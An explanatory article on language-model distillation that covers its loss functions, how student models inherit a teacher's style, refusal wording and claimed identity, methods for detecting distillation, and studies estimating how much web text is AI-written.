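# How language models inherit another model's style, refusals and claimed identity through distillation

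## How a model comes to be trained on another model's output

Distillation is a method of training one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to make small, cheap models from large ones and to give new models training examples that would cost far more if people wrote them. The student usually becomes more capable, but it can also pick up features its developers did not want, such as stock phrases, a particular way of declining requests, or the teacher's name, so that one company's chatbot identifies itself as another's.

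Developers may collect a teacher model's output on purpose to train a student model, or the output may already be on the web when they gather their training data. When a model falsely identifies itself as another model, much of the argument over what that proves is about which of these happened.

### From base model to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in the calculation.

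Pretraining is the first stage and uses the most text. The developer runs the model over a very large collection, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable each time. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Some add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, to teach knowledge of a particular field. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the US AI company Thinking Machines, includes code and medical databases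 among its examples.

In use, the finished assistant often also receives a system prompt, hidden instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt often includes the model's name, and it can set other things too. For example, Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, takes from a system message how much effort to spend on a task, as Raschka notes in his write-up of the model. The character that the user meets is the model's persona, which covers its style, its description of itself and its typical conduct. A base model has no settled persona and can continue a text in the voice of a novelist, a customer-service agent or any chatbot whose answers were in its pretraining data.

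### Loss functions, and what the teacher must reveal

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015 as a way to train a student model to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. People now use "distillation" for almost any training on a stronger model's output, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training. The methods differ in where the training text comes from and in how much of the teacher's calculation the student's developer can see. Each method has its own loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

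Soft-label distillation keeps the 2015 idea. Take any text and stop at position $t$. Call everything before that point the context, $c_t$. The teacher gives each possible next token $a$ a probability $q(a \mid c_t)$ and the student gives it $p(a \mid c_t)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p\big) = \sum_t \sum_a q(a \mid c_t)\,\ln \frac{q(a \mid c_t)}{p(a \mid c_t)}$$

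The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Many implementations minimise the cross-entropy $-\sum_a q \ln p$ instead. The two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which does not depend on the student, so minimising one minimises the other, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. If the teacher gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.7 and "irritation" 0.2, the student learns both figures, whereas a written answer would contain only one of the words.

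Training a student model to match its teacher's probabilities requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position, and the two models must normally share a vocabulary. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies that sell access to a model through an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers) do not provide this information. Outsiders can therefore use this method only on models whose weights are public.

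Hard-label distillation replaces the probabilities with a text $u$ that the teacher wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_t \ln p(u_t \mid c_t)$$

A low value means that the student gives the teacher's text a high probability. Lambert derives the formula from the soft-label one. Matching the teacher over whole answers would require a sum over exponentially many possible answers, so Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush proposed in 2016 using one high-probability answer in place of all of them. This makes the method ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples that a model wrote. Because it needs only text, anyone who can question a chatbot and store the replies can do it, although the terms of service for commercial models have long forbidden it for competitive purposes.

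A student model trained on finished teacher texts sees only the contexts that a good writer would reach. Once it makes a mistake, it faces a context unlike those in its training, and further mistakes become more likely. Song and Zheng cite an analysis from robotics and control in which the worst-case total error grows with the square of the text's length. Thinking Machines compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose brilliant moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

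On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the text $y$ while the teacher only scores it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, q\big)$$

The on-policy loss swaps the student and teacher in the divergence, so it is large where the student writes something the teacher would hardly ever write, whereas the soft-label loss is large where the student gives little probability to something the teacher might write. The developer often computes just one number per token, $\ln q(y_t \mid c_t) - \ln p(y_t \mid c_t)$, and makes the token more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a small Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens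 that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from everything before it.

The developer must be able to run the teacher on the student's text and read off its probabilities, and in the standard version both models must split text into the same tokens. Lambert thinks this is partly why the method does well within a single lab's family of models.

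### Deliberate distillation since 2023

Alpaca and Vicuna made hard-label distillation popular in 2023. Researchers at Stanford built Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on about 52,000 prompts with answers from an OpenAI model. Vicuna's developers also fine-tuned LLaMA, using ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Yan's *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* lists both among about a dozen instruction-tuned models that learned from a stronger one.

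The datasets have since grown from roughly 10 million tokens for Alpaca, by Lambert's count, to about 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples from 2025. The number of prompts rose only to 1.2 million, so most of the growth came from the teacher's answers, which went from around 200 tokens each to more than 8,000 as models began to write out their reasoning.

By 2026, training models on other models' output had become routine. Lambert judges that model-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, though leading labs still guard their data on which answers people prefer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.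 In the same post, Anthropic called distillation widely used and legitimate, and said leading labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones.

American companies also train on data from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to train Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes some training data as "synthetically generated or augmented" but doesn't name a teacher model, so a reader couldn't use the card alone to trace an odd phrase in Inkling's answers to its source.

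On-policy distillation has also spread. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it in post-training. Much of its appeal is that it needs less computing than reinforcement learning. In the Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines republished, a model scored 74.4% on a mathematics test after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, against 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

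People disagree about how much ability students gain from their teachers. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that model-written text gives a new model a good start in reasoning but thinks people have overstated its role in Chinese progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation contributes less as labs do more reinforcement learning. He also holds that Chinese models pick up the habit of calling themselves Claude during the supervised stage. These two claims are compatible, since a stage that adds little ability can still change what a model calls itself.

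### Accidental distillation

Developers can distil a model without meaning to. People paste chatbot answers into forums, articles and code repositories, and developers later collect those pages as training data. Pretraining applies the same hard-label loss to these answers as to the rest of the text. This unplanned presence of model-written text is called contamination. It differs from a deliberate dataset mainly in being uncontrolled, since nobody chose the teacher and the answers may appear without their questions or in the middle of an article about chatbots.

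In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues found a pattern that may reflect this route. They used adversarial prompts to push models into false statements about their origin and counted how often a model claimed to be another known system. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights scored 0.211 as a base model and zero after post-training. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights went from 0.288 to 0.082. The researchers conclude that base models show more distillation. It seems safer to conclude only that a base model hasn't been trained in which name to give, so any chatbot text in its pretraining data shows more plainly in its answers. That text may not be there by accident, since, as Beren notes, developers can add model-written text on purpose during pretraining.

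### One training record, token by token

Suppose a student's training data includes this record. A user asks which common painkiller can harm the stomach, and the assistant answers, "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding. As an AI language model made by OpenAI, I cannot examine you." The developer applies the hard-label loss. The table treats each word as one token and uses made-up but plausible probabilities for a student that has just finished pretraining.

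| Next token | What it carries | Student's probability $p$ | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Upward push, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | fact | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| bleeding | fact | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| As | style | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| language | style | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI | maker's name | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The last column is the slope of the loss with respect to the score that the model gives the correct token before turning scores into probabilities. The size of this slope determines how hard training pushes that score up. As Thinking Machines describes it, the student moves towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to produce that token itself.

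The second column is only a guide for the reader and isn't used in the calculation. If the student had given "Ibuprofen" a probability of 0.10, that word would have contributed 2.30 to the loss, the same as "OpenAI". In this record, the opening of the disclaimer and the maker's name account for about three quarters of the loss in the table, because the student already knew a fair amount about the medicine but hadn't learned to talk like a chatbot.

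Training on a single record changes the model very little. But while the fact about ibuprofen may appear in only a handful of records, the disclaimer and the name can recur in thousands, on every subject, and each one shifts the model in the same direction. Lambert explains the Claude claims in a similar way, saying that next-token training teaches clusters of tokens that then reappear regularly in the model's output. Developers can prevent this by deleting such records or editing the name out, if they look for them.

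The other two losses would treat the record differently. Under soft-label distillation, the student would match the teacher's probabilities for every possible maker at the position after "made by", including small ones for rival companies. On-policy distillation would not use the teacher's answer. If the student never wrote a sentence about its maker, the teacher would have none to score. If it wrote "made by Alibaba", giving "Alibaba" a probability of 0.6 where the teacher gave 0.001, the score would be $\ln 0.001 - \ln 0.6 \approx -6.4$, a strong push away from that word. But as Song and Zheng explain, an update from the sampled token alone raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them, so a name the student almost never produces gains almost nothing. On-policy training by itself should therefore work poorly for introducing a new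 name but well for strengthening one the student has already learned from hard-label training.

### What a student may inherit

Style is how a model answers, whatever the subject, including its frequent words, layout, length, and disclaimers such as the one in the record. An identity claim is a model's statement of its name or maker, and an identity mismatch is a claim that differs from the official facts. Style and identity claims often appear in the same sentence, but a developer can remove a name with a search-and-replace and leave the style unchanged.

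Refusals have two parts, and a student model may inherit one without the other. Refusal wording means the phrases a model uses to decline, and the refusal boundary is the line between the requests it declines and those it answers. A student could copy its teacher's apology word for word and still answer requests the teacher would decline.

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose one way, such as avoiding harm to people even when that makes the task go somewhat worse. Style, names and refusals are visible in the training text, but dispositions may not be. Tang and Yen (2026) report in *Imprinting* that students can acquire a disposition from a teacher's correct answers to ordinary science questions. Their students' willingness to comply with harmful requests showed no consistent link to the teacher's disposition, which is a good reason to measure refusals and dispositions separately.

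## Stock phrases, disclaimers and style in students

Two models can give the same advice about ibuprofen in different styles. One opens with "Certainly!", lists the risks in bullet points and ends by suggesting a visit to the doctor, while the other states the same facts in two plain sentences. Student models pick up a teacher's style quickly, sometimes without gaining much of its ability, but it is much harder to work out afterwards where a model got its style.

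### Why style is easy to learn

Like the disclaimer in the ibuprofen record, a teacher's style recurs in nearly every answer, while most facts appear in only a few. A few hundred answers can therefore teach a student the style well but very little about the world. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) describes a training set built on this assumption. The researchers made 599 examples to teach one model a new style of reasoning and 387 to teach another, and did not much care whether the answers were right.

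A base model can also produce much of a chatbot's style before any fine-tuning. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2, a base model from Meta, with its chat version. They collected the chat version's answers to 1,000 prompts. For each token in these answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked that token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three, leaving only about one in thirteen that it would have been unlikely to write.

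Those tokens came mostly from openings, connecting words and disclaimers, such as "However", "Here" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. They mostly chose the same words to convey knowledge. In one example, both ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first. The pattern was similar for Vicuna, the student of ChatGPT described earlier. The researchers then gave base models a system prompt and three examples in a chatbot's style, without any further training. Some of these models matched or beat fine-tuned models on the researchers' test questions.

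Counting tokens makes the change look smaller than it is, because the base model always continued text that the chat version had already written. On its own, the base model might have repeated the question or made up new ones, since one different token at the start can change everything that follows.

A student model picks up detectable traces of its teacher very early in training. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers from one of three teachers and tested it after every 16 examples. After 32 examples, their method correctly identified each of the three teachers from four candidates. The method measures how much training has raised the probability the student gives each candidate's text, so a person reading the student's answers might not have noticed anything yet.

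### Style without ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested whether a student that sounds like its teacher also performs as well. The researchers fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT conversations, mostly posted online by users, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

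Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights scored 17% before imitation and 10% after it. The 13-billion model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The researchers explain the gap by what the students had copied:

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
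|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so these figures are roughly the highest a perfect imitator could reach. The students came close on every measure, and their tone had reached that limit by 20 million tokens. The paper prints ChatGPT's and a student's answers to a question about a machine-learning algorithm. Both have an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the student's is completely wrong.

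The fall in accuracy may be partly due to style, since a student trained on conversations may lose points for its wording as well as its errors. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short answer, and the researchers point to a tension between conversational training data and such tests.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation was a "false promise" for closing the gap with the best closed models. That conclusion fits their tests of broad imitation by small models with little data. Even then, narrower imitation worked better. After training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 22% and the 13-billion-parameter model 27%. Later students have learned from far more text, including the teacher's written reasoning, and often gain ability. In controlled experiments by Rawat and colleagues, 19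 of 24 students improved on their base models.

Later work has also blurred the line that Lin and colleagues drew between style and ability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that stylistic tokens help organise an answer. A model that begins with "To find" tends to restate the goal and work in steps, and then reaches correct answers more consistently. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the debate and cites evidence of steady gains from more post-training data, which would be surprising if post-training taught only style. Style does seem to account for much of what changes when a small amount of data turns a base model into an assistant, but distillation may teach other things too.

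### Classifying a model by its answers

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how distinctive different models' answers are. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model to predict which model had written an answer, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only the first token of each answer, accuracy was about 50%.

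The researchers then altered the answers to see which features mattered. When they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy stayed at 88.9%, so word choice carries much of the signal. ChatGPT favours "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favours "according to" and "based on". When they kept the formatting but replaced all the text with a placeholder, accuracy was 73.1%.

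A classifier still reached 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers, and 58.1% on summaries of them. Models evidently differ in what they include as well as in how they word it. The classifier therefore measures more than style in the strict sense, which covers only differences in wording when the content is the same.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned one Qwen base model twice, once on answers from Llama and once on answers from Gemma, and a classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, a student's style depended far more on the model whose answers it learned from than on its base model.

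The classifier may not reliably identify a model's teacher. The researchers tested something close to this by leaving one model out of the training and checking which of the others the classifier assigned its answers to. It labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, but it also labelled 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers as coming from Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a great deal of synthetic data. Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as designed for distillation from GPT. If that is right, the classifier labelled many of the teacher's answers as its student's, so its labels don't show which model learned from the other. The classifier also has to choose one of the models it knows, even if none is a good match.

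### Scoring similarity to one reference model

Lee and colleagues, who counted false identity claims, also developed a response-similarity score. They gave every model prompts from three collections, covering everyday chats, mathematics problems and difficult user requests. A language model then graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and content.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, and Qwen-Max, a closed model from Alibaba, scored 4.17, just below the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o. The researchers took higher scores as a sign of more distillation. To check the score, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data for three rounds. Its score on the difficult requests rose from 3.55 after the first round to 4.22 after the third.

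This check shows that copying raises the score, but other things can raise it too. Two capable models will often solve a mathematics problem by the same steps and reach the same result, and the judge scores logic and content as well as style. The study also measured the overlap in adjacent word pairs between each model and GPT-4o, and Llama (0.213) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.220) hardly differed.

Results for models with a known teacher raise more serious doubts. DeepSeek openly distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller ones. When compared with R1's answers to the mathematics problems, the six scored between 3.24 and 3.78, and the larger ones generally scored higher. On the same problems, R1 scored 4.68 when compared with OpenAI's o1-preview, while OpenAI's own full o1 model scored 4.50. The score probably depends heavily on ability, since otherwise these results would make R1 a closer copy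 of o1-preview than R1's own students are of R1.

Language models may also be unreliable judges of this kind. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, asked two of them to name the teacher of twelve public models descended from R1's students. Each judge got at least eleven right on mathematics prompts, but at most one on ordinary conversation, where stock phrases ought to be easiest to see.

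### Same style, no common training

Two models can share a style without either inheriting it from the other. This can happen when two companies each pay people to rate answers, and the raters prefer confident answers with headings and bullet points, as Gudibande's crowd workers seem to have done. After enough training, both companies' models write that way, even if neither was trained on the other's output. A score based only on how similar their answers are would treat them as teacher and student.

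Clean examples of a student copying its teacher's style are hard to find, since chatbot text on the web may have reached both models. But research on whether models are becoming alike gives some idea of how much similarity to expect without copying. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models are converging on the same few ideas. Part of the evidence was that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors fell into two main clusters. The original work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, and any two answers about time will look alike by that standard. The critique argues that the baseline should instead be answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The original pairs passed the threshold for high similarity only two to three times as often as these baseline pairs.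 The original work also had no human answers for comparison.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that current models tend to express similar content in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, models grew more alike in overall meaning and in some features of organisation, but less alike in wording and in how they address the user. Shared wording should therefore be better evidence of copying than a shared message or layout. This is only a rough guide, because some of the models compared may have been distilled from the same teachers.

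One way to allow for convergence is to ask whether a model is closer to the suspected teacher than other models are. Jang and colleagues do this using patterns of grammar, meaning short runs of word types such as article, adjective, noun. For a student $S$ and a candidate teacher $T$, their score is

$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\big]$$

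Here $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the teacher's typical grammar, $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates from that teacher on the same prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. A strongly negative score means the student is closer to the teacher than the other candidates usually are. If raters push all models towards the same style, the other candidates also move closer to the teacher and the score stays near zero.

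The method attributed all twelve of R1's public descendants to R1, on both conversation and mathematics, although ten of them had been trained further without any new R1 text. The researchers also followed 13 public series of models through their training. In all of them, the teacher's patterns appeared during distillation and were still detectable after every later stage. Reinforcement learning may therefore fail to remove a borrowed style. A lasting style may also affect the identity a student claims, since it could lead the student to a name that its training data never mentions.

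Jang and colleagues note that the method can identify only a teacher on the list of candidates, and that it does much worse when the list includes close relatives of the teacher. Further supervised fine-tuning can hide an earlier teacher, so a negative result doesn't rule one out. They warn against treating the output as conclusive evidence of a model's training history.

Rawat and colleagues instead compare the student with an earlier version of the same model. If $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss per token on a candidate teacher's text, and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's loss on the same text, the score is $\ell_R - \ell_S$. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. Including $\ell_R$ corrects for teachers whose text is easy for any model to predict. When the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the student's probabilities identified it every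 time with this correction and never without it.

This test can also fail. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the researchers had the teacher use an unusual answer format. With R1 as the teacher, accuracy fell to zero when they had R1's final answers but not its reasoning. Makers of closed models often hide the reasoning, so the method may be weakest in the most disputed cases.

The best evidence of copying comes from habits that nobody would want for their own sake. Raters may reward bullet points, but they have little reason to reward an odd choice of characters. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use odd Unicode characters unusually often, and Rawat and colleagues found traces of this in all four students they had trained on o1's output. They found a weaker trace in three Gemma models that they had no reason to think were students of o1, so even an odd habit isn't proof by itself. Likewise,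 the Claude-like phrases in the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 are stronger evidence of copying the more arbitrary they are.

A teacher model's owner can also plant a meaningless habit in it. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a hidden mark that makes a model slightly prefer certain words in certain contexts. A detector found the mark in 79% and 81% of texts by students of two marked teachers, and in about 1.4% of texts by students of unmarked versions. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) develops another mark for detecting distillation. Convergence can't explain a habit that the owner chose at random, but the owner has to plant it before anyone collects the data, so this method doesn't help with text already in circulation.

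## How assistant-written text spread across the web

The owner of a chatbot can watermark its future answers, but people have already published many unmarked ones. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbot text has appeared in shop listings, journal articles and small-business websites, and developers have collected those pages as training data. They may not know how much of their training data was written by models, or which models wrote it.

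Text used for deliberate distillation can also contaminate another model's training data. Vicuna's developers chose to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, but a web crawler could have collected the same conversations for the pretraining data of another developer who had no intention of copying ChatGPT.

### Routes into a training collection

Assistant-written text enters pretraining data mainly through web pages, which make up most of that data. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that web pages account for 81.1% of the tokens in Dolma 1.6, an open English-language collection from the Allen Institute for AI. Nearly all of these pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. Code makes up 13.4% of the tokens, Reddit posts 2.9% and academic papers 2.3%. Model-written code can enter through public repositories, but detectors built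 for prose don't measure how much.

Some assistant-written text on the web comes from sellers who publish whatever a chatbot returns. Anchorage Daily News' *AI bots are everywhere now* (2024) reported chatbot error messages in listings on Amazon and eBay, in blog posts and on X. One listing on a wallpaper site was titled "Sorry, i Cannot Fulfill This Request As This Content Is Inappropriate And Offensive". Presumably a program had pasted the chatbot's reply into the title field without anyone reading it. Amazon removed the listings the reporters asked about, but a crawler that visited earlier would have kept a copy. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* mentions similar phrases in Amazon reviews and on social media.

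### Leftover phrases in academic papers

Chatbot text is easiest to recognise when the chatbot describes itself. *Walking Through AI's Most Overused Phrases*, a post by Pangram, which sells AI detectors, explains that such phrases often come from refusals and that people almost never write them. In March 2024, The Scholarly Kitchen's *The latest crisis* discussed a paper whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Another paper contained an apology from "an AI language model" for having no access to patient data. Neither journal had retracted its paper at the time.

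Several people then counted such phrases with Google Scholar, a search engine for academic articles. jpluimers (2024), in *Some phrases that might set apart text-content as LLM generated*, found about 45 results for "As an AI language model". 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reported 115 for "As of my last knowledge update". HKUST Library, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used searches designed by the researcher Guillaume Cabanac and found about 100 published papers with such phrases. The largest count comes from Academ-AI, a collection of papers with suspected undeclared AI text, whose compiler, Glynn (2024), had analysed the first 768 by November 2025.

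These numbers are tiny compared with the size of the literature. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, drew on more than 2.4 million articles from a single open-access database. But a phrase search misses chatbot text if the author read it and removed the phrase. It also catches papers that quote the phrase while discussing chatbots, which is why jpluimers excluded results containing "chatgpt" or "llm". According to Sapling's *ChatGPT's Favorite Phrases*, ChatGPT often wrote "as a large language model" in its first months and seems to have done so less since. Counts of that phrase could therefore fall while the amount of chatbot text rises.

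Kousha and Thelwall tracked 12 words associated with language models across six scholarly databases from 2015 to 2024. A jump in such words across a whole literature can reveal chatbot use that left no disclaimer, but it can't show which papers used a chatbot.

Leftover phrases have a disproportionate effect on a student model because they combine a chatbot's description of itself with its way of refusing requests. A base model trained on enough of them may produce refusals before anyone trains it to refuse.

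### Estimates of the share of AI text

Four studies have used detectors to estimate how much of the web's text is written by language models. According to Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*, the search-marketing firm Graphite took 65,000 web addresses from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector Surfer judged no more than half of it to be human. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive at the time of their first capture. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled from all pages in Common Crawl's snapshots, including old ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did the same on a larger scale and in all languages, and corrected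 for the detectors' mistakes.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | English articles and lists, January 2020 to May 2025 | Surfer | About half of new articles |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% of new pages by mid-2025 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots | Open Pangram | 10% of all pages in July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
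| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots | Open Pangram and Binoculars | About 24% of all pages in August 2026; 32.8% of English-only pages |

Much of the variation in estimates of AI text on the web comes from differences in what researchers counted. A snapshot of the whole web includes many pages older than ChatGPT, so its AI share is lower than the share among new pages. Estimates also depend on whether researchers count pages that are only partly AI-written. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine text, cites a 2025 analysis of 900,000 new pages by Ahrefs, a maker of search-marketing tools. Ahrefs found that 74% of the pages included at least some AI content.

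The two figures of 35% are weaker evidence than two independent measurements of the same thing would be. Dolezal and colleagues measured new pages in mid-2025, whereas Bestvater and colleagues pooled everything published between ChatGPT's release and July 2026. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew samples carried a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these pages are not a random subset. Both teams also used detectors from Pangram, and detectors from one company can miss the same texts. When Visokay and colleagues tested two Pangram detectors on a standard benchmark, the commercial detector missed 36% of the AI texts that the open detector had missed, but only 4% of those the open detector had caught.

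### How far to trust the detectors

Pangram's detectors are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples of human and machine text. Binoculars needs no such training and compares how predictable a text is to two language models. Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram v3 after testing four detectors on 20 model-written and 20 human texts at each length. It made no errors on texts longer than 50 words. But the model-written texts came straight from a chatbot, while real web pages include menus, templates and text that people have edited afterwards.

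Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on real pages by running detectors on web snapshots from before 2022. Almost nobody published chatbot text then, so any page a detector flags is probably a false alarm. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text on a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. The commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged, which supports the idea that Open Pangram's flags were errors.

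Knowing the error rates lets researchers correct the raw count. If $f$ is the share of pages flagged, $s$ the share of AI pages that the detector catches and $e$ the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then the true share $\theta$ satisfies

$$f = \theta s + (1-\theta)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{f-e}{s-e}$$

Visokay and colleagues built a much larger model on this principle, with separate error rates for different kinds of page, but the simple formula is enough to show that their results conflict with Pew's. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of pages, with false alarms of about 1%. If their detector caught 72% of AI text, as Open Pangram did in one of Visokay's tests, the true share would be about 13%. For the true share to be the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages, the detector would have to catch only about 28% of AI text, well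 below the 66% to 100% it caught on the English benchmarks.

So missed pages probably don't explain the gap, but the two teams prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and they found AI text about twice as often on long pages as on short ones. Pew's researchers scored the whole body of each page and used a different threshold. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, it seems safest to put the share of English pages with AI text in mid-2026 between a tenth and a third.

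The larger study also has weaknesses. In the fitted model, Binoculars was barely better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. The researchers also had no labelled AI pages from the web, and they note that the data can't separate a change in the detector's ability to catch AI text from a change in the amount of AI text. If newer chatbots are easier to catch, some of the measured growth isn't real. The non-English figure of 17.0% is even less reliable, since the detector caught only 36.3% of the non-English AI text in the one benchmark available, which used models from 2023.

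### Which pages have the most

The studies agree more on where AI text is common. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the lowest rank, which covers nine in ten sites, contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the highest. The lower ranks include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, the kind of business that might use an AI website builder from Wix, Hostinger or others. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .edu and .gov ones. Pew's figures are all lower but follow the same order. Newspapers show a similar pattern. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American articles from summer 2025 that found AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers.

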